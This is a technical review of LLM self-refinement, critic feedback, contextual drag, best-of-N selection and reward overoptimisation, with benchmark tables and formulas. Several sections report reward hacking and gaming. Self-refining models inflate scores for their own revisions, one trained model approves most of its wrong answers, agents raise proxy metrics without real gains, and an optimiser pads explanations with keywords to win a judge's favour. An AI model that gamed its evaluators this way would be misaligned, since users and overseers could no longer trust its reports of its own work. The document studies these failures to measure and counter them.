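| Claude Opus 4.1 | 18.7 | 20.8 | 98.4 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 8.1 | 7.9 | 91.4 |
| Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct | 4.7 | 4.6 | 69.7 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 1.4 | 1.0 | 30.1 |

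Without feedback, Gemini 2.5 Pro gained 1.8 points and had the highest final score. DeepSeek-R1 lost 0.1 points, which looks like 0.2 because of rounding. No model gained more than 2.6 points. With 1,000 problems, a score near 30 per cent has a sampling error of about 1.4 points, so many of these changes are hard to distinguish from no change. All 34 models date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may revise better.

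Guidance helped most models a great deal. Claude Opus 4.1 had already reached 81.7 per cent after one revision. GPT-5 wrote the second-best first answers but finished below DeepSeek-R1, so drafting and editing seem to be partly separate skills. However, the tests limited reasoning models to 10,000 tokens, which may have cut some of GPT-5's work short.

These results are better evidence of a model's ability to edit than of its ability to judge, because the feedback includes the grading criteria. For example, the checklist for a law essay might include the item "Does the answer explain that the contract had to be in writing?" A model that receives this as feedback hardly needs to work out what was missing. GPT-4.1 also applied the checklist both to produce the feedback and to assign the final score.

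### What a checklist gives away

In a further test, Lee and colleagues gave two models the whole checklist but didn't tell them which items their answers had failed. The percentages that passed at the fifth turn were:

| Information given | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 31.3 | 4.6 |
| The whole checklist | 75.8 | 48.2 |
| The items it missed | 94.7 | 69.7 |

The checklist alone raised both scores by about 44 points, and pointing out the missed items added another 19 for Gemini and 22 for Llama. Llama still failed on 30 per cent of the problems with this feedback. The feedback identified exactly which items it had missed, so it must have either lacked a way to fix them or failed to carry out the fix.

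Lee and colleagues conclude that some models can refine their answers but struggle to identify what needs fixing. That is probably right, but the 44 points don't measure only the ability to find faults, since a checklist item can also reveal how to fix them. A cleaner test would separate items that only name a topic, such as "Does the answer discuss the form of the contract?", from items that include the answer.

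In another test, models given only half of the checklist dealt well with the faults in that half but continued to miss those in the other. A checklist therefore has to include everything important.

Self-refinement looked more promising in law. Without feedback, Claude Opus 4.1 gained 7.8 points and Gemini 2.5 Pro gained 5.0, while changes in science and mathematics ranged from −1.2 to +2.5 among the leading models. Bar exam essays must cover many separate issues, so a second attempt can add one that the first missed without undoing anything. If that explains the gains, rereading may also help with omissions in other long texts. But GPT-5 improved in mathematics and statistics and did poorly in law.

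Revision also made some results worse. For DeepSeek-R1, 19.1 per cent of results went from right to wrong between the second and third turns, while 8.1 per cent went from wrong to right. These figures apparently refer to checklist items, because 45 per cent were right at the start, when only 8 per cent of whole answers passed. The share of whole answers that passed barely moved, so most of the damage must have been to answers that already failed at least one item, which a pass rate for whole answers does not show.

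### A stronger critic and running code

*FinLFQA* (Long, Hu and colleagues, 2025) compared different critics on 1,008 financial questions. Each question requires the model to compare two companies' quarterly reports, make calculations and cite evidence. The reference answers average only three or four clauses, so the results apply more to dense answers than to long ones.

In the refinement loop, the model writes an answer that includes Python code for its calculations, and a program runs the code. The same model then criticises the answer in the light of the results and revises it. GPT-4o graded the answers from 3 to 15. Self-feedback made little difference to large models. GPT-4o's own score went from 13.7 in one pass to 13.5, and Llama-3.3-70B's from 12.0 to 12.1. Smaller models got worse with their own criticism and better with criticism from a suitable outside model:

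| Model | Source of criticism | Score | Accuracy of figures (F1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | None, one pass | 9.8 | 27.0 |
| | Itself | 9.2 | 25.6 |
| | Fino1-8B | 10.0 | 30.9 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | None, one pass | 7.5 | 19.9 |
| | Itself | 6.7 | 18.5 |
| | Llama-3.3-70B | 8.0 | 22.9 |

F1 combines the share of numbers in an answer that are correct with the share of required numbers that the answer contains. Fino1-8B is the same size as Llama-3.1-8B but was trained further on financial data, so a useful critic doesn't have to be larger if it has more training in the subject. The model receiving the criticism also needs some ability. Llama-3.2-1B, the smallest tested, didn't benefit from the 70-billion-parameter model's criticism.

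A large model is normally better used to write the answers than to criticize a smaller model's. Llama-3.3-70B scored 12.0 when it wrote the answers, but its criticism raised the 3-billion-parameter model's score only to 8.0. The small model scored higher, 8.9, without criticism when it divided the work into two steps, writing the answer first and adding the citations and code afterwards.

Running the code for feedback raised the proportion that ran successfully from 26.3 to 29.8 per cent for GPT-4o and from 20.1 to 27.3 per cent for Llama-3.3-70B. Long and colleagues credit the execution results, which show the model why its code failed. But the figures in the answers were no more accurate, with F1 going from 39.4 to 38.9 for GPT-4o and from 36.5 to 36.6 for Llama. Code can run without errors even when it uses the wrong number from a report. Comparing the output with a known result gives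 much stronger feedback, as in the programming experiments with TextGrad and TMPC, but someone has to supply that result.

### Turning questions into revision instructions

A source document can take the place of a known result when the task is to summarise it. Nguyen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *LongSumEval*, use it to give a model specific instructions for revising a summary:

1. An evaluating model writes 6 to 12 questions about the most important information in the document.
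2. It tries to answer them from the summary alone. The coverage score is the share it can answer, and the unanswered questions show what to add.
3. It writes 4 to 10 questions and answers based on the summary, then answers the same questions from the document.
4. If the two answers to a question differ too much, the program treats the claim in the summary as inconsistent and supplies the document's answer as a correction.
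5. The writing model revises the summary, with the document and either the unanswered questions or the corrections in its prompt. The program repeats the process until both scores are high enough or it reaches a limit.

For the footbridge summary, the question "How much will the new bridge cost?" would have no answer in the summary, and a question about how long the work will take would have different answers in the source and the summary. This feedback shows both what is wrong and how to fix it, so the writing model mainly has to edit.

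The comparison of answers is crude, however. The refinement tests measured similarity by word overlap and required a value above 0.6. "About 18 months" and "about 8 months" share two of their three words, so they score 0.67 and the error passes. "Eight months" and "8 months" score only 0.5, which would trigger an unnecessary correction.

Nguyen and colleagues report these average scores before and after revision:

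| Documents | Coverage before | Coverage after | Consistency before | Consistency after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patents | 0.549 | 0.767 | 0.820 | 0.875 |
| Medical papers | 0.535 | 0.725 | 0.762 | 0.796 |
| Scientific papers | 0.532 | 0.586 | 0.778 | 0.732 |

For patent summaries that began with coverage below 0.60, average coverage rose from 0.430 to 0.790, an 83.72 per cent increase that the paper reports as its largest gain.

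The evaluator that produced the feedback also calculated these scores. Its settings remove nearly all randomness, so it probably measured coverage with the same questions the writing model had just received. Even so, scientific summaries that started with low coverage reached an average of only 0.604. The writing model must have left many of the questions unanswered, or the evaluator failed to find the answers. Nobody rated the revised summaries by hand. The researchers claim that structured feedback substantially outperforms plain self-refinement, but they did not compare the two.

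People rated the questions and judged that only 60 per cent of the sets covered all the key aspects of the document. When the evaluator reported finding no answer, it was wrong in one case out of eight. A loop that relies on the evaluator will therefore sometimes prompt the writing model to add information that is already there.

Revision also reduced consistency for scientific papers. Nguyen and colleagues suggest that a model looking for missing information in a long document may pick up related material that doesn't belong. They recommend correcting facts before extending coverage, but their published algorithm extends coverage first. That order seems safer because the later fact check can still catch errors in the added text.

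### Contextual drag

Even when feedback is accurate, the next attempt can fail because the faulty draft is in the prompt. Cheng, Zhu and colleagues (2026) found in *Contextual Drag* that a wrong solution in the context makes similar errors more likely in new attempts. They tested 11 models on mathematics, science, code and puzzles, using problems that strong open models solved only some of the time. Each model tried a problem with no draft, one wrong draft, or two. They prompted the models to check each draft step by step, give a verdict on it, and then write a correct solution.

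The table shows percentage accuracy on 21 problems from HMMT 2025, a mathematics competition, and 653 problems from the Game of 24. The proprietary models were tested only on the HMMT problems.

| Model | HMMT, no draft | One wrong draft | Two | Game of 24, no draft | One wrong draft | Two |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 99.4 | 99.4 | 98.2 | – | – | – |
| GPT-5 | 91.1 | 84.8 | 85.7 | – | – | – |
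| Nemotron-32B | 80.4 | 65.5 | 64.6 | 79.5 | 56.7 | 51.5 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 61.0 | 48.5 | 49.1 | 77.3 | 56.9 | 57.1 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 58.6 | 20.5 | 24.7 | 78.3 | 41.6 | 39.3 |
| Qwen3-32B | 49.7 | 36.9 | 41.4 | 78.5 | 43.4 | 25.5 |

Most open models lost 10 to 20 points in mathematics, and GPT-OSS-20B lost far more. The strongest models were fairly resistant, with Gemini 3 Pro losing at most four points in each of four mathematics competitions. The effect is also smaller in an ordinary loop, since many drafts are correct and correct drafts generally help.

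The Game of 24 illustrates the pull of a wrong draft. A player has to make 24 from four numbers, using each exactly once. With 4, 7, 8 and 8, one solution is $(7 - 8/8) \times 4$. Suppose a wrong draft begins with $7 - 4 = 3$ and ends with $3 \times 8 + 8 = 32$. A model influenced by this draft might try $3 \times 8 - 8$, which is 16. No calculation that starts with $7 - 4$ can reach 24, so the model has to change the first step, not just the last.

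Every solution in this game can be drawn as a tree of operations, and Cheng and colleagues counted the changes needed to turn one tree into another. When the prompt included a wrong draft, the models' solutions were closer to that draft than when it didn't, so the models were reusing the draft's structure, not only its final answer.

Better fault-finding doesn't fully solve this problem. Even when models were told that the draft was wrong and warned not to copy it, their accuracy dropped substantially on most tasks. In the cases where the model itself had correctly judged the draft to be wrong, the Nemotron models recovered much of their accuracy and sometimes exceeded their scores without a draft. GPT-OSS-20B still scored far below its accuracy without a draft, so a model can reject a solution and still follow the same line of reasoning.

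This can make a revision loop worse than no revision. When GPT-OSS-20B repeatedly revised its previous answer, its accuracy gradually declined. Taking the most common answer from independent attempts steadily improved accuracy, because none of those attempts had an earlier error in its prompt. The comparison covers only this model, one of the most susceptible in the study, so other models may not decline in the same way.

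### Cleaning the draft or starting again

One remedy is to improve the draft before using it. In the *revise* method, the model first rewrites the draft. In the *filter* method, it works out a general strategy from the problem and keeps only those steps of the draft that are correct and useful. The table gives the results in per cent for HMMT 2025 and for GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions:

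| Prompt | GPT-OSS-20B, HMMT | GPT-OSS-20B, GPQA | Nemotron-32B, HMMT | Nemotron-32B, GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No draft | 58.6 | 47.0 | 80.4 | 66.8 |
| Wrong draft, with instruction to check it | 20.5 | 16.9 | 65.5 | 49.4 |
| Wrong draft, without that instruction | 42.3 | 26.7 | 67.6 | 39.4 |
| Revised draft | 62.2 | 33.3 | 74.4 | 48.2 |
| Filtered draft | 45.8 | 43.7 | 92.0 | 68.5 |

The prompts with cleaned drafts contained no instruction to check them, so the third row is the fairer comparison. For GPT-OSS-20B on HMMT, most of the apparent gain from filtering comes from leaving out this instruction.

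Discarding the draft and starting again from the original prompt would produce the scores in the first row. Only three of the eight cleaned results beat those scores, and cleaning at least doubles the computation. So a fresh start is the better default for a short problem when the draft is known to be wrong. But it is hard to know that a draft is wrong, and a program that discards every draft also loses good work.

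Another option, if the model isn't frozen, is to train it to start over when a draft is wrong. Cheng and colleagues trained GPT-OSS-20B on 80,000 examples in which it reused a correct draft or solved the problem afresh after finding an error. On ten hard problems from AIME 2024, its accuracy with a wrong draft rose from 17.5 to 40.6 per cent, compared with 51.9 per cent for the original model with no draft. On HMMT 2025, it rose only from 21.2 to 27.8 per cent. The trained model also made less use of correct drafts.

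Even context without mistakes can mislead a model. Wang, Liang and colleagues (*From Harm to Help*, 2025) gave reasoning models good worked solutions to similar problems, and the models' accuracy fell. The models sometimes copied steps that didn't fit the new problem. Removing the examples after the model had reasoned, but before it wrote the final answer, recovered part of the loss.

Discarding the whole draft makes less sense for a long text, where most of it may be sound. TMPC does something closer to filtering when it keeps high-scoring segments and leaves the rest out of the prompt. This may protect a long response from some contextual drag, but Cheng and colleagues tested problems with definite answers, and the results may not hold for prose.

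### The dispute over self-correction

Researchers disagreed about self-refinement as early as 2023. Madaan and colleagues reported large gains from *Self-Refine*, in which a model criticises and rewrites its own drafts. Later that year, Huang, Chen and colleagues argued the opposite in *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*. According to Lee and colleagues, that paper tested repeated self-correction on reasoning problems such as school arithmetic and found that it often failed to improve results consistently without high-quality outside feedback.

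The two sets of results conflict less than the claims do, since Self-Refine barely improved performance on mathematics either. A model can detect a missing required word by comparing the sentence with the request, but finding a mistaken step in a calculation may require the knowledge it lacked when it made the mistake.

The worked examples in Self-Refine's prompts also showed the model what kind of fault to look for, so the method falls between self-refinement and the RefineBench test in which the model receives the whole checklist. Some of its success may have come from the guidance people wrote into those examples.

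The success of self-refinement depends more on whether the model can tell what a good answer requires than on whether the task involves prose or reasoning. RefineBench includes many free-form questions, and most models still made little progress on them when refining on their own. The requirements may be obvious from the request, as with tone or a list of required points, or they may depend on expert knowledge that appears only in a hidden checklist.

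Contextual drag is another reason self-correction can do harm. With its old solution in the prompt, a model may do worse than it would have done from scratch, rather than just failing to find its mistakes and wasting computation. Whether this happens depends on the model, which may be one reason experiments with different models reach different conclusions.

### What an outer loop adds to reasoning models

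Before answering, reasoning models write a long chain of intermediate text in which they try alternatives and correct mistakes. This already does some of what a revision loop was designed to do, so adding a loop around such a model is useful only if it improves on that.

In RefineBench, models trained to reason were slightly better at refining their own answers than comparable ordinary models. The reasoning version of Qwen3-30B gained 1.4 points over five turns, while the ordinary version lost 1.6. The ordinary version still finished ahead, at 19.3 per cent against 17.4, because its first answers were better. OpenAI's reasoning model o1 lost 0.2 points, while its ordinary model GPT-4o lost 1.4.

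DeepSeek-R1 did most of its checking before the first answer, and prompting it to revise again didn't restart the search for a better approach. From the second turn on, its reasoning text shrank by 69.7 per cent, and phrases associated with self-correction became much rarer. On one problem, about throwing balls into boxes, the model tried several approaches in the first turn. By the third, it was mainly checking whether the existing answer was consistent, and it concluded that the answer needed no substantive changes.

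Gemini 2.5 Pro scored higher when it reasoned longer within a turn, but its scores improved only slightly from one turn to the next, however long it reasoned. This suggests that extra computation may help more in the first answer than in rounds of unguided revision.

Reasoning models gained at most 2.6 points when they revised without outside feedback, but the proprietary ones gained between 50 and 85 points when they were told which requirements they had missed. A failed test, a fact from a source or a requirement that the user forgot to mention gives a model information it could not get by rereading. An outer loop is therefore most useful to a reasoning model when it supplies such information. A program can often add the information to the original request and have the model start again without seeing the failed draft.

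## Checking that a higher score means a better response

Generating several responses and keeping the highest-scoring one raises the average score even if all the responses are equally good. Every scorer makes errors, and the highest-scoring response is usually one whose score is too high. Khalaf, Verdun and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, compare this to the winner's curse in auctions, where the highest bidder tends to have overestimated the item's value.

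### How much selection inflates a score

Suppose $N$ responses are equally good, and the scorer's errors are independent and follow a normal distribution with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. If $\Phi(t)$ is the probability that one error is below $t$, the probability that all $N$ errors are below $t$ is $\Phi(t)^N$. The average error of the winning response follows from this:

| Responses | Average error of the winner |
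|---|---|
| 1 | 0 |
| 5 | 1.16 |
| 10 | 1.54 |
| 20 | 1.87 |
| 60 | 2.32 |

Best-of-20 therefore appears to gain 1.87 points although nothing has improved. A win rate from the same scorer is just as misleading. *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* (Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) proves that best-of-N beats a single response from the frozen model in at most $N/(N+1)$ of comparisons when the same reward is used to select and judge the response. For best-of-20 the limit is 95 per cent, and a scorer that assigned random scores would reach it.

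Responses usually do differ in quality, so part of the gain is real. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, give a formula for the simplest case, in which the score $S$ is the true quality $X$ plus an independent error $Z$, both normally distributed:

$$\mathbb{E}[X \mid S=s] = \mathbb{E}[X] + \big(s-\mathbb{E}[X]-\mathbb{E}[Z]\big)\,\frac{\mathrm{Var}(X)}{\mathrm{Var}(X)+\mathrm{Var}(Z)}.$$

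If quality and error both have a standard deviation of 1, the top-scoring draft of 20 scores 2.64 points above average and is 1.32 points better, so half of the apparent gain is real. If the standard deviation of quality is 0.5 and that of error is still 1, the top draft scores 2.09 points above average but is only 0.42 points better. The second case is probably closer to how a good model behaves, since its drafts are mostly decent and differ less from one another.

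### When quality falls

In that simple case, a higher score always predicts better quality, so selecting from more responses never does harm, but in practice it can. To study this without paying for thousands of human judgements, Gao and colleagues replaced people with a reward model with 6 billion parameters. This "gold" model labelled 100,000 pairs of responses, which they used to train smaller proxy reward models. They then selected responses by their proxy scores and checked the gold scores of those selected. As $N$ grew, the proxy score kept rising, while the gold score rose and then fell.

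*Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) uses "overoptimisation" only for cases where a higher proxy score lowers the true reward. A flat true reward is also a failure in practice, because the extra computation hasn't improved the response.

Huang and colleagues, who proved the coverage limit on all sampling methods, also showed in 2025 why more samples can hurt. For rewards between 0 and 1, and leaving out constants, best-of-N falls short of an ideal policy by at most about

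$$\frac{C\,\log(1/\varepsilon)}{N} + \sqrt{N\,\varepsilon^2},$$

where $C$ measures coverage and $\varepsilon^2$ is the scorer's mean squared error on the frozen model's own samples. The first term shrinks as $N$ grows because a larger set is more likely to include a good response. The second grows because a larger set is also more likely to include a response that the scorer badly overrates. Four times as many samples double it. Huang and colleagues prove that in some cases the harm really does grow at this rate.

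If one response in a thousand has a fault that earns it the top score, best-of-20 returns such a response about 2 per cent of the time. The rate rises to about 6 per cent for best-of-60 and 63 per cent for best-of-1,000. The scorer would still do very well in an ordinary accuracy test, since it would be right about the other 999 responses.

Khalaf and colleagues prove that, under fairly general conditions, true quality changes direction at most once as $N$ grows. This makes the best $N$ easier to find for someone who can measure true quality. The theorem doesn't show that the rise and fall is inevitable, as they claim, because quality could also rise throughout, fall throughout, or fall and then rise.

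### How far best-of-N moves from the original model

Selection changes which responses a user is likely to get. Gao and colleagues measured this change by the KL divergence, the same quantity that RLHF penalises, and calculated it for best-of-N as

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}} = \log N - \frac{N-1}{N}.$$

Beirami and colleagues proved that this formula, which many papers treat as exact, is only an upper bound. With natural logarithms, its values are:

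| $N$ | Upper bound on the divergence |
|---|---|
| 20 | 2.05 |
| 60 | 3.11 |
| 1,000 | 5.91 |
| 60,000 | 10.00 |

The bound can be loose when a model has only two equally likely responses. At most, best-of-N always returns the better one, so the divergence never exceeds $\log 2$, or 0.69, however large $N$ is. For long text the bound is nearly exact, because the model almost never writes the same response twice. If no response has a probability above one in a million, the bound exceeds the true divergence by less than 0.01 at $N=60$.

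Gao and colleagues found that the gold score follows a simple curve in $d$, the square root of the divergence:

$$R(d) = d(\alpha - \beta d).$$

The curve, fitted to results for up to 1,000 samples, correctly predicted results for up to 60,000. It peaks at $d=\alpha/2\beta$. With invented values of $\alpha=1$ and $\beta=0.25$, the peak is at about 148 samples, where the gold score is 1. The score is 0.92 for best-of-20 and 0.99 for best-of-60, but falls to 0.66 for best-of-60,000.

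Larger proxy models and more preference pairs led to better gold scores. With fewer than about 2,000 pairs, the proxies were barely better than chance. A larger writing model gained less from selection, but its gold score peaked at almost the same divergence. All these results use another model's judgement as the standard, so they may miss faults that people would notice but the gold model would not.

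The divergence formula applies only to responses sampled independently from the original prompt. A refinement loop changes the prompt in every round, so after 20 responses its output can diverge much further from the frozen model's than best-of-20 output does. This is part of the loop's appeal, but it can also produce text that the scorer rates less reliably.

### When a model judges its own revisions

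In *Spontaneous Reward Hacking in Iterative Self-Refinement*, Pan, He and colleagues (2024) tested such a loop on 23 college application essays. One copy of a model graded each essay from 1 to 10 and suggested improvements, and another copy rewrote it. The researchers repeated this five times with GPT-3.5 and with GPT-4. People then graded the essays using the same rubric.

With GPT-3.5, the judge's scores rose well above the human scores, which fell in the last round. Both kept rising only for grammar and punctuation. For depth, detail and style, human scores stopped improving after one revision or got worse. GPT-4 also overrated its revisions, but by less, and the human scores for its later essays rose.

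A GPT-3.5 judge that had no access to the earlier drafts and comments gave scores close to the human ones, so the conversation history seems to have caused much of the inflation. The gap between judge and human scores also became statistically insignificant when the judge and the writer had access to different numbers of earlier rounds, but a test with so few essays could easily have missed a real gap. Grading each draft in a fresh conversation is still an easy precaution.

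Xu, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Pride and Prejudice*, measured *self-bias*, the average amount by which a model's score for its own text exceeds the true score:

$$\text{Bias} = \frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}\big(\hat\theta_i-\theta_i\big).$$

Here $\hat\theta_i$ is the model's score for text $i$ and $\theta_i$ is its true score. A model that overrates some texts and underrates others by the same total has a bias of zero, so the researchers also measured whether the errors were lopsided. They tested six models on translation, maths, and writing a text that includes about 30 given words. Bias generally grew as the models refined their answers.

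In a small check of Yoruba-to-English translations, one graduate student graded 50 examples per model before refinement and after ten rounds, on a scale from −25 to 0.

| Model | Bias at the start | Bias after ten rounds |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 8.1 | 14.6 |
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | 19.6 | 21.9 |
| Gemini | 9.6 | 17.6 |

The human grades did not measurably improve for any of the three. In one example, the original sentence is about mice that no longer have diabetes, but GPT-4 translated it as being about four rats that had developed it. Two revisions changed little more than the wording, yet GPT-4's score for the translation rose from −11 to a perfect 0, while the human score was −11 both before and after.

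The program accepted a revision only if the model scored it higher than the previous version. This rule selects revisions that the model has overrated as well as ones that are better. Overrating occurred even on the word test, where a model only has to check which words are missing. By the fifth round, GPT-3.5-Turbo's share of texts with no missing words had risen from about 2 to about 20 per cent, but its own estimate of that share had risen much faster.

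### Newer tests

The models in those two studies are old, and current ones may judge better. But evidence from 2025 and 2026 suggests that the problem persists and also affects measures that look more objective than a model's ratings.

*More Convincing, Not More Correct* (2026) trained Qwen3-4B on its own judgements of its answers. After training, the model approved 91 per cent of its wrong answers, up from 65 per cent, while its accuracy stayed flat. When the training instead rewarded exact matches with the correct answers, accuracy rose by three percentage points. The wrong answers that won approval became shorter on average, so a correction for length wouldn't have exposed them. Judges from other model families had some of the same blind spots. The experiment changed the model's weights, so it is only indirect evidence about frozen models, but a test-time search can exploit the same blind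 spots.

Running the code doesn't rule out overoptimisation either. *SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) reports on agents that repeatedly rewrote programs to raise an easily computed performance measure. The measure rose without any gain on the real task in 74 per cent of attempts to speed up code for graphics processors and 47 per cent of attempts to improve algorithms.

A judge that agrees with people in a small test may not do so elsewhere. In *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026), a judge prompt matched human labels 80 per cent of the time on the 15 code directories used to tune it, but only 51.9 per cent of the time on the full set of 54 repositories. The optimiser also began every explanation with a paragraph full of keywords that raised the judge's scores. Tuning a judge is itself a search for a high score, so the judge's accuracy needs testing on examples not used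 for tuning.

Refinement still needs a judge. In *Refine-n-Judge* (2025), when a model kept refining its answers without one, the answers grew wordier, and the ninth version beat the sixth only 40 per cent of the time.

### Selecting more cautiously

One remedy is to sample a candidate instead of always taking the one with the top score. Soft best-of-N picks each candidate with probability proportional to $\exp(\lambda r)$, where $r$ is its score. At $\lambda=0$ all candidates are equally likely, and as $\lambda$ grows the method approaches ordinary best-of-N.

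HedgeTune, by Khalaf and colleagues, sets $\lambda$ or $N$ from a sample of responses that have both proxy scores and true scores. It converts each proxy score to a percentile $u$. For soft best-of-N, it looks for the setting at which

$$\mathrm{Cov}\big(r_{\text{true}}(u),\,u\big)=0$$

among the responses the procedure returns. At that point, a higher proxy score no longer goes with higher quality, so stronger selection would stop helping.

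They tested this in a simulation where the proxy was correct except for the top 5 per cent of 60,000 responses, among which better responses got lower scores. With about 50 or more samples, cautious selection had a true reward about 10 per cent higher than best-of-N. In a second experiment, with trained proxies, cautious selection reached the peak true reward and avoided the later fall. When the proxy was consistently wrong, the best setting was not to select at all.

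The drawback is that people or a better, more expensive scorer must supply the true scores. Khalaf and colleagues present this as a one-time calibration, but a setting that works for short questions may not work for 3,000-word reports.

Huang and colleagues propose a different rule, InferenceTimePessimism, which gives each response the weight

$$w(y)=\max\left\{0,\ \frac{\hat r(x,y)-\lambda}{\beta}\right\}.$$

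Here $\hat r$ is the score, $\beta$ sets the degree of caution, and the program chooses the cut-off $\lambda$ so that the weights average 1. This $\lambda$ is unrelated to the $\lambda$ of soft best-of-N. Suppose four responses score 0, 0.2, 0.6 and 1.0, and $\beta$ is 0.2. Then $\lambda$ is 0.4 and the weights are 0, 0, 1 and 3, so the program returns the highest-scoring response 75 per cent of the time and the second-highest 25 per cent. With a larger $\beta$, the program would sometimes return the lower-scoring responses too.

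Because the weight grows in proportion to the score, a single very high score dominates less easily than it would under an exponential rule. Huang and colleagues prove that, with a suitable $\beta$, this method achieves the best possible guarantee up to a constant factor. For any fixed $\beta$, its guarantee doesn't weaken as $N$ grows.

The gains in practice were uneven. The table shows the percentage change in Phi-3-Mini's accuracy on GSM8K, relative to a single response, when the methods could use up to 8,192 samples:

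| Reward model | Best-of-N | InferenceTimePessimism |
|---|---|---|
| OASST | −5.6 | 0.9 |
| Gemma-RM | 4.1 | 5.6 |
| Llama-RM | 12.1 | 12.0 |
| ArmoRM | 13.1 | 12.4 |

Caution clearly helped only with OASST, the smallest and weakest reward model. Changing the reward model made a difference of up to 19 points, while changing the selection rule made a difference of at most 6.5. Huang and colleagues also used the best value of $\beta$ they found, which a user without the correct answers couldn't identify. A better reward model, where one exists, therefore helps more than a better selection rule. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) reported another pessimistic form of best-of-N, which kept improving on GSM8K as $N$ grew, while the ordinary form improved and then declined.

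### QAlign

Another remedy is to sample from the reward-weighted distribution instead of searching for the highest-scoring response. *Sample, Don't Search* (Faria and Smith, 2025) does this with a method called QAlign. QAlign targets the distribution that RLHF would ideally produce, which is the frozen model's distribution reweighted by $\exp(r/\beta)$.

No program can sample from this directly, because doing so would require a sum over all possible responses. QAlign approaches it through a chain of small changes:

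1. The frozen model writes a complete response $y$.
2. The program picks a random position in it, with every position equally likely.
3. It keeps the text before that position and has the model write a new ending, which gives a new response $y'$.
4. The reward model scores $y'$, and the program accepts it with probability

$$\min\left\{1,\ \exp\!\left(\frac{r(x,y')-r(x,y)}{\beta}\right)\frac{|y|}{|y'|}\right\},$$

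where $|y|$ is the length of $y$ in tokens. If it rejects $y'$, it keeps $y$.

5. It repeats steps 2 to 4 for as long as the budget allows, then chooses a final answer from the responses in the chain.

Suppose $\beta=0.5$, the current response has 200 tokens, and the new one has 240 and scores 0.5 lower. The acceptance probability is $e^{-1}\times 200/240$, or 31 per cent. If the new response scored 0.1 higher than the current one, the program would always accept it. The length ratio only corrects for longer responses having more positions at which to cut, and is not meant to penalize long answers.

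For questions with definite answers, the final step returns the most common answer. For open-ended text, it returns the response that shares the most wording with the others. It is therefore less likely than best-of-N to select a single response with an unusually high reward.

Best-of-N moves further from the frozen model with every extra sample, while extra steps in QAlign only bring it closer to a fixed target distribution. But that target still contains the reward model's mistakes. Because it weights responses exponentially by reward, a response overrated by 2 points has 55 times the probability it should at $\beta=0.5$. Huang and colleagues also prove that this weighting can fall short of the best guarantee whatever the value of $\beta$.

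Faria and Smith compared the methods at 1,024 samples each, using Tülu 3 8B before its preference training. Voting picks the most common answer and doesn't use a reward model, while weighted voting counts each answer in proportion to $\exp(r/\beta)$. The last column shows voting with the DPO-trained version of the model.

| Benchmark | Best-of-N | Voting | Weighted voting | QAlign | DPO model, voting |
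|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 31.6 | 49.4 | 53.0 | 58.0 | 55.8 |
| GSM8K | 74.3 | 86.3 | 85.2 | 87.8 | 87.9 |
| TruthfulQA | 45.3 | 43.7 | 46.1 | 51.5 | 45.4 |
| MMLU-Redux | 57.1 | 59.4 | 62.2 | 62.5 | 62.7 |
| IFEval | 59.3 | 72.6 | 49.5 | 75.4 | 76.2 |
| Average | 53.5 | 62.3 | 59.2 | 67.1 | 65.6 |

QAlign's lead over best-of-N exaggerates the benefit of its sampling, since plain voting also beat best-of-N by nearly nine points. QAlign's 4.8-point lead over plain voting is a fairer measure. QAlign scored slightly below the DPO model on three of the five benchmarks, and its higher average comes from MATH-500 and TruthfulQA. IFEval, which tests whether a response follows instructions, is the only benchmark of the five with open-ended responses.

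The method is also less suited to long text than these results suggest. Changing the opening means discarding everything after it. In a 600-token response, a cut falls within the first 20 tokens once in 30 steps on average, and the opening changes only if the program accepts an entirely new continuation. A chain could therefore spend a long time improving the conclusion while keeping a poor introduction.

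### A separate scorer

A different scorer should judge the selected response, whatever rule was used to select it. If the second scorer's errors are independent of the first's, it won't tend to overrate the winner. If the errors have a correlation of 0.5, half the inflation remains, which is 0.93 points for best-of-20 in the earlier example. The correlation may be much higher for two reward models trained on the same preference pairs.

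Several planning and refinement results lack this separation, including TMPC's average reward on long responses and InferenceGuard's safety rates. These scores show that the search found higher-scoring responses, but not how much better the responses became.

### Measuring a long response

A single overall score is especially weak for long text, because an extra example in one section can offset a new error in another. To compare two procedures by the beekeeping guides they write, an evaluator needs separate measures of what each guide gets right, what it leaves out and whether its parts agree.

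To measure *factual accuracy*, an evaluator divides each guide into single claims and checks each claim against a reliable source. Suppose 36 of the first guide's 40 claims are right, and 51 of the second guide's 60. The first is 90 per cent accurate and the second 85 per cent, but the second has 15 more correct claims as well as 5 more errors. Which guide is better depends on how serious the errors are, so the evaluator should report the counts and mark the dangerous errors. Accuracy alone also favours cautious guides, because a guide with a single true sentence scores 100 per cent.

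*Coverage of requirements* corrects for that. Before reading either guide, the evaluator lists what the request asked for, such as start-up costs, equipment and a calendar for the first year. The share of items each guide satisfies shows gradual progress, and the share of guides that satisfy every item shows how often a user gets everything they asked for. Neither share is a good measure of how well a guide handles each item. The word test used by Xu and colleagues is an extreme case, because a text can contain all 30 words and pass even if it makes no sense.

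Omissions need a separate check because people rarely ask for everything they need. A beginner may not think to ask about allergic reactions to stings. For a summary or a translation, the evaluator can look for each important point from the source. For other text, an expert can list the essential facts in advance, and the evaluator can add to that list any important claims that appear in only one of the guides. The check will still miss anything that neither the expert nor any of the guides mentions.

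A beekeeping guide lacks *consistency between distant parts* if its second section recommends opening the hive every week and its sixth recommends every month. An evaluator can find such contradictions by collecting the claims about each subject, number or date and comparing them across sections. Comparing every pair of the guide's 60 claims would take 1,770 comparisons, which a program can do, but many would need a model's judgement. A guide can also avoid contradicting itself by being wrong in the same way throughout or by being too vague, so an evaluator should measure accuracy and coverage as well as count contradictions.

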